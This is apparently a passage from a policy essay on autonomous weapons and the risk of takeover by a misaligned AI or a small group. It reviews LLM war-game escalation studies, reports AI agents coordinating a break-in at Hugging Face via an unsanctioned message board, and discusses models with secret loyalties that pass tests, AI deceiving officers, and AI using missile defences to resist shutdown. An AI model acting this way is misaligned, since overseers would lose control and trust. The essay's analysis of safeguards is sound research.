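Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the simulation represented accidents by randomly making some actions more extreme. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

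Payne did not have humans play the same games for comparison. His games also always produced a winner, which may discourage concessions in a way that real diplomacy does not. Jensen and colleagues instead used single multiple-choice questions and found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models about 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but most of these were threats. A newer Gemini model chose actual use most often, at 1.9 percent of the time.

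A game gives a model more chances to escalate than a single question does, but this explains only part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 26 percent of such games, far below the rates Payne found. The models differed too, but the setting probably matters a great deal.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a fixed crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An officer who asks such a model once cannot know whether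 its advice reflects the crisis or the wording of the question.

### What states have done since 2019

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that cost $130 million. Although relations were already very tense, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. By contrast, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force.

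Later incidents followed the same pattern. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China protested but did not use force. The next month a Russian jet forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and the United States did not strike back. NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 without starting a wider war.

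Leaders had other reasons for restraint in these cases. In most of them, for example, both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders have also shown restraint after deaths. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane, and the two countries settled the crisis without fighting. Two incidents in 2015 allow a closer comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a Russian jet. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone but responded to the loss of the jet by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

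The war in Ukraine is poor evidence on whether automation makes governments more willing to start wars, because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting. But it shows that a government can start a major war without machines to spare its soldiers. Russia invaded in 2022 with a large army and few drones, and it has kept fighting despite very heavy casualties. The American war with Iran better fits the argument that leaders go to war more readily when fewer of their soldiers are at risk, since bombing endangered relatively few American soldiers. But leaders could bomb from aircraft and fire missiles long before AI, and software that speeds up targeting does not explain why they chose to fight.

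The strongest evidence is that states show restraint after losing a drone, at least when losses are few and nobody dies. There is fair evidence that people support force more readily when it spares their own soldiers, but little evidence that this has caused a war. Flash war is still a conjecture, and the fighting in Ukraine and Iran has not tested it, because people still pilot most drones in Ukraine and Maven only proposes targets for people to approve.

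### Hotlines and circuit breakers

Governments can still prepare for a flash war before they know how likely one is. They can set up hotlines, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can help leaders explain an accident if they have hours to talk, but it would be useless in an exchange of fire that lasts two minutes. It also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

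Safety rules could prevent some accidents. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a war game about a future crisis in the South China Sea in which the United States and China have large uncrewed forces. Existing rules for ships and aircraft often assume a crew, for example by requiring lookouts. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened the game, worked out possible rules for uncrewed craft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Shugart thinks that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, and that predictable behaviour on even one side reduces the risk of accidents.

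An army could also let software shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to order any strike on the forces that launched them. The automatic part of the exchange would then be much less likely to escalate, because interceptors don't strike enemy territory. Alternatively, the army could allow a few automatic counterattacks before requiring new permission, but an enemy who knew the limit could exhaust it with decoys. A commander under heavy attack might also switch the limit off, and the other side would have no reliable way to tell.

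## How automated forces bear on takeover by an AI or a small group

Hotlines and circuit breakers depend on legitimate governments still commanding their machines. Some people fear that governments could lose that command. An AI might pursue aims its makers never intended, or a ruler, general or company executive might use machines to do what once took thousands of willing soldiers. Either could end in a takeover, in which an AI or a small group gains control of a country or the world and nobody else can take it back.

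### Why a drone's recognition software cannot take over

An object detector processes one video frame at a time and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how well the label matches. Steering software turns the position of one box into commands for the motors. The detector has no aim that lasts beyond the flight and can't compare plans. Its parameters are fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from the mission. It produces only labelled boxes and their scores, so it can't write code, send a message or copy itself to another computer.

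A detector cannot do any of the things an AI would have to do to take over: pursue an aim for months, predict how people would respond, hide what it is doing, obtain money or computers, and survive attempts to switch it off.

Narrow weapons can still do enormous harm. A faulty update could send thousands of drones after the wrong targets on the same day, although the attack would end when the batteries ran out. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival, but autonomous weapons could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war. It suggests factories could make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. That looks far too high, because Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to build at most 15 million drones in 2026, and at that rate ten billion would take more than 600 years.

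### How an AI could gain command of a force

A misaligned general AI could gain control of weapons by breaking into the computers that send a fleet its orders or software updates, or by deceiving an officer into giving the orders it wanted. A government could also put it in command, believing it to be loyal. Agent Network, the Pentagon's project for AI agents that help run battles, is a step toward putting AI in command, though people still command the forces.

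Yudkowsky and Soares think losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). Present systems give some evidence that general agents can act together against their developers' wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents could write code and divide up work, which a drone's vision software cannot do, so the incident is evidence about the kind of AI that might seize a fleet, not about the fleet's own software.

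Today's robotic forces would be of little use to an AI or small group that seized them. Nobody can redirect a drone that has no antenna once it is in the air, and a fibre-optic drone can be controlled only through its own cable. People have to charge, arm and launch nearly all drones. Stocks also run down fast. If the Pentagon reaches its target of 200,000 small attack drones, they would last 10 to 20 days at the rate Ferguson estimates Ukraine uses them. An AI that captured the whole stock would need thousands of people to keep working for it, or automated depots and factories.

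A robot that carries ammunition raises few legal problems, and a machine that builds drones raises even fewer. But each replaces people whose refusal to work would stop a force captured by an AI or a small group. A country that had automated its supply lines, maintenance and production would therefore be more vulnerable to a hostile AI than one that had only let its drones pick targets.

### Would a superintelligence need an army?

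Many people who fear superintelligence think it could win without any existing weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded much research on AI risk, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that even AIs of roughly human ability could win this way through sheer numbers. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that a large population of AIs without bodies should worry us just as much.

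An AI could run in large numbers because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would then use enough computing to run about 300 million copies for a year, while 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would be enough for only about 300. Nobody knows how much computing such an AI would need, so these figures mainly illustrate how steeply the danger could rise with scale.

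A population of AIs like that could earn or steal money and pay people to act for it, often without their knowing who employed them. It could also build what it needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a data centre full of AIs more capable than Nobel laureates could obviously take over if it wanted to. He expects it to improve itself and quickly solve robotics.

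The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives robots a larger role, but mostly robots that do not exist yet. In its scenario, an AI gains power in one country by manipulating people and working with human allies, perhaps as adviser to a politician who wins an election or through a staged military coup. It then builds a large robotic industry there and uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms against everyone else. According to the essay, people are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons at the outset, because those who run nuclear forces are very cautious and fear being hacked. The AI would get those weapons later, by gaining power in the country that has them.

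If these writers are right, giving up drones would do little to protect anyone from a superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence that tries to seize power has a 95% chance of succeeding with computers alone and a 99% chance if it also commands a robotic army. The army adds 4 percentage points. For a weaker general AI, the army might raise the chance from 5% to 30%, adding 25 points. These numbers are invented, but existing weapons should generally make the most difference for an AI that is capable enough to use them and unlikely to succeed without them.

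A state that banned superintelligence but put its remaining general-purpose models in command of robots would still face this second kind of risk. It is smaller than the risk the ban removes, but it would grow as the state automated more of its army.

The claim that no army is needed is also hard to reconcile with the limits on factories and testing that slow every new weapon, because those limits apply to a hostile AI too. If building a robotic industry takes years, q is lower than Mowshowitz thinks, people have longer to notice and respond, and an existing army becomes a more valuable shortcut. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could transform warfare overnight therefore has more reason to worry about who or what commands existing forces.

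People could try to stop a hostile AI by cutting the power to its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same threat to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. But an AI that controlled the air and missile defences around a data centre could shoot down the attackers and stay switched on, which is all it would need to do at first.

### How rivalry could pull stronger models into command

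Governments could hand command to an AI one decision at a time, without the AI having to seize it. Suppose one army's planning model produces good orders in a minute, while a rival army's officers take an hour. To keep up, those officers start approving their own model's plans with little checking, and later let it issue routine orders by itself. Both governments then want a stronger model, so they give developers more chips and ask for fewer tests. This gives the developers a military reason to come closer to superintelligence, even though neither government has decided to build one.

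In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 100 million, of whom 10 million each could work on military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He thinks a nation even three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and jointly produce enough AI-powered drones. A rival government that believed this would have a strong reason to speed up. Zvi agrees with Amodei about withholding chips, but doubts that this adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

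Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models leaves little time to find out how well they are aligned. To address this problem, ControlAI proposes penalties for countries that put general-purpose AI into command loops.

Still, military demand is only one cause of the race. Companies developed Claude and ChatGPT for civilian customers before the Pentagon adopted either, and they would have kept improving them if the Pentagon had bought nothing. Military buyers might help in one respect, since generals have more reason than most customers to insist that a system follow instructions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires this, although the requirement does not guarantee that models will meet it.

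Competition in cheap drones probably contributes least to the risk of takeover. A drone maker wants small, efficient chips and detectors that it can retrain in days, and developing these doesn't bring anyone much closer to superintelligence. The competition would contribute more if governments concluded that a drone fleet is of little use without a very capable model directing it, so the arguments for general military AI matter for takeover as well as for winning wars.

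### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Rulers have always had to rely on other people to use force for them, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days of starting. Refusal doesn't always succeed. When the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the leadership replaced him and other units opened fire.

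The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose it. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with a 5 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If machines cut the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal can prompt others and one success can win over the undecided. But far fewer people are in a position to expose a plot that needs only five.

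Amodei has made this warning repeatedly. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, mentions a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* reports that he later gave CBS News the example of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a few. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to.

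*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the fullest treatment of the subject and describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A small group could use AI to seize power in three ways. The first is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold the constitution, but a president could have military AI built to follow the president's instructions even when they break the law. The second is secret loyalty. A company executor foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve them when it mattered. If that model later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access. A few people in a company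 or government could have far more capable AI than anyone else, and set millions of copies to work planning a coup, breaking into computers or designing weapons.

Davidson and colleagues think a takeover could happen before an army is fully automated. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. Cheap drones could help a faction keep them out. Choussat (2026) notes that $500 drones have let Ukraine and Iran blunt the conventional forces of much stronger rivals, and a few thousand plotters might use them against tanks sent to restore the government.

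Narrow weapons are enough to create much of the takeover risk. A drone that attacks whatever matches its categories has no loyalty and will work for anyone who holds its activation codes. The equivalent of a secret loyalty would be an ordinary back door, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. A few hidden lines in a software update could let somebody else give the orders.

A usurper with only narrow drones would still depend on many people. Drones can kill a crowd or keep people indoors, but they can't question a suspect, collect taxes or run a power station. The usurper would need officials for that, or a general-purpose model good enough to replace them. Current drones also offer some protection because they need many pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025, and each of them could refuse to fly. If one person could launch a swarm of 100, as Scharre suggests, full autonomy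 would leave only a hundredth as many people to refuse. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore protects against coups, and would do so even if the software never misidentified a target.

A coup of this kind could also lead to an AI takeover. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that someone using AI to seize power must trust it with the job and can't easily call on other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it would already control the army. A misaligned AI's easiest way to gain control of a force might be through an ambitious general, although some who fear AI takeover treat coups by humans as a separate problem.

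### Keeping more hands on the controls

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, and that independent teams examine the models, their training data and the code for secret loyalties. They say security should hold even against a company's senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Several independent groups should have access to the most capable models, they argue, so that no faction has a monopoly.

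Amodei would ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons by police and soldiers, though he accepts their use against foreign enemies. He also wants these weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A panel of lawyers or judges might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority, or both.

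Each version has a problem. A drone without an antenna can't receive a court order, and an enemy who hacked the off switch could ground an air force during a war. Training a weapon to judge orders is harder still. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has described the dilemma that people may be unable to control a weapon that can disobey commands it considers illegal, but a weapon that can't disobey them removes one of the old barriers to atrocity. Software that only recognises vehicles can't recognise a coup, so for a narrow drone any check has to come before launch.

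One such check is to divide the authority to activate a large force, as nuclear forces do by requiring two people to act together. Suppose a swarm needs codes from any three of five officials. If each has a 10 percent chance of going along with an unlawful order, and they decide independently, at least three do so only 0.9 percent of the time. If each can be reached in an emergency 90 percent of the time, at least three can be reached 99.1 percent of the time. The army gives up very little readiness, and the risk falls elevenfold. The benefit disappears if one leader can appoint all five, so some should answer to the legislature or the courts.

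Requiring a code divided among several people would work better for releasing a thousand drones over a city than for missile defence, which has only seconds to fire. Missile defence is also less useful to someone plotting a takeover, who would mostly need it to protect a headquarters from attack.

The ban on suppliers' off switches in Trump's June memorandum guards against a coup by a company, but not against one by a president or a defence secretary. An off switch held by judges would not break the ban, though it would conflict with the memorandum's aim of giving soldiers tools they can rely on.

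### A weapons treaty as practice for governing AI

Aguirre also argues that negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would prepare governments for the harder task of governing advanced AI. Both involve secrecy, states that fear coming second, and machines whose behaviour people can't fully predict. He thinks the danger in both comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. A treaty on general AI would need the cooperation of armed forces, but most existing bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD, deliberately exclude military questions. Autonomous weapons are unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and when he wrote, few companies made money from them. He therefore saw them as the easiest area in which to win agreement among military powers and show that a race can be avoided.

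Others in the same circles had doubts before he made this case. After Elon Musk and more than 100 experts urged the United Nations to ban such weapons in 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to do good, should put no effort into the campaign for a ban.

Critics who answered Aguirre directly objected instead that work on a weapons treaty would be practice for the wrong event. One saw at least a 30 percent chance that the first sufficiently powerful general AI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, and a treaty about warfare would be an odd tool for governing that work. Aguirre accepted that the work on weapons would be less relevant if general AI developed mainly in private companies and governments played a minor part, but he thought it sensible to prepare for several possibilities.

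Aguirre and the critics disagreed most about how much harm a bad treaty would do. The critics wanted to see a workable text before any campaign. They feared that a vague rule would achieve nothing, for instance by requiring only that someone in an office press "confirm" all day, and that AI companies would then resist later, more important rules. They also thought laws are much harder to repeal than to pass. Aguirre replied that each agreement tends to make the next one easier, citing the conventions on biological weapons and outer space. One critic doubted the outer space example, saying that legal experts had found that treaty ambiguous and an obstacle to industry.

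Another worry was that a treaty could only delay autonomous weapons, because universities, delivery companies and makers of farm drones all develop the navigation software these weapons use. Aguirre answered that an amateur's weapon is far less dangerous than what major powers would build in an open race.

The strongest models came from companies selling to civilians, as the critics expected, but the military became deeply involved within a few years, as Aguirre feared. More than a decade of talks in Geneva has not produced the easy win, which is discouraging for the hard case if this is the easy one. One lesson from the talks is that a treaty on advanced AI should not depend on a forum where any one member can veto it.

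Verification skills would transfer less well, because checking drones' software settings does little to prepare inspectors to count chips and monitor data centres.

A weapons treaty might do more against coups than against superintelligence. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rid arsenals of the machines most useful for terrorising a population. But the CCW applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances, so a protocol under it would not stop a government from using such weapons on its own protesters. Preventing that would require national law of the kind Amodei proposes.

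The table rates how much each type of system would add to the danger of takeover by each route. The ratings are judgements and assume that people can at first switch off or overrule the system.

| System | A misaligned AI uses the force | Rivalry speeds the race to stronger AI | A small group seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robots and automated depots | Low alone, but they keep a captured force running | Very low | Low to moderate, because they replace support troops |
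| Drones with terminal guidance | Low, because each needs a pilot | Low | Low, because many pilots could refuse |
| Automatic missile defences | Moderate if they protect a data centre | Low | Low to moderate, as protection for plotters |
| Autonomous drones with narrow software | Moderate, if a general AI gains command | Low | High |
| General-purpose model advising a headquarters | Moderate, through the advice it gives | Moderate | Moderate, because it replaces planners |
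| General-purpose agents commanding robots | High | High | High |
| Superintelligence | Very high, with or without an existing force | Very high | Very high, if anyone can control it |
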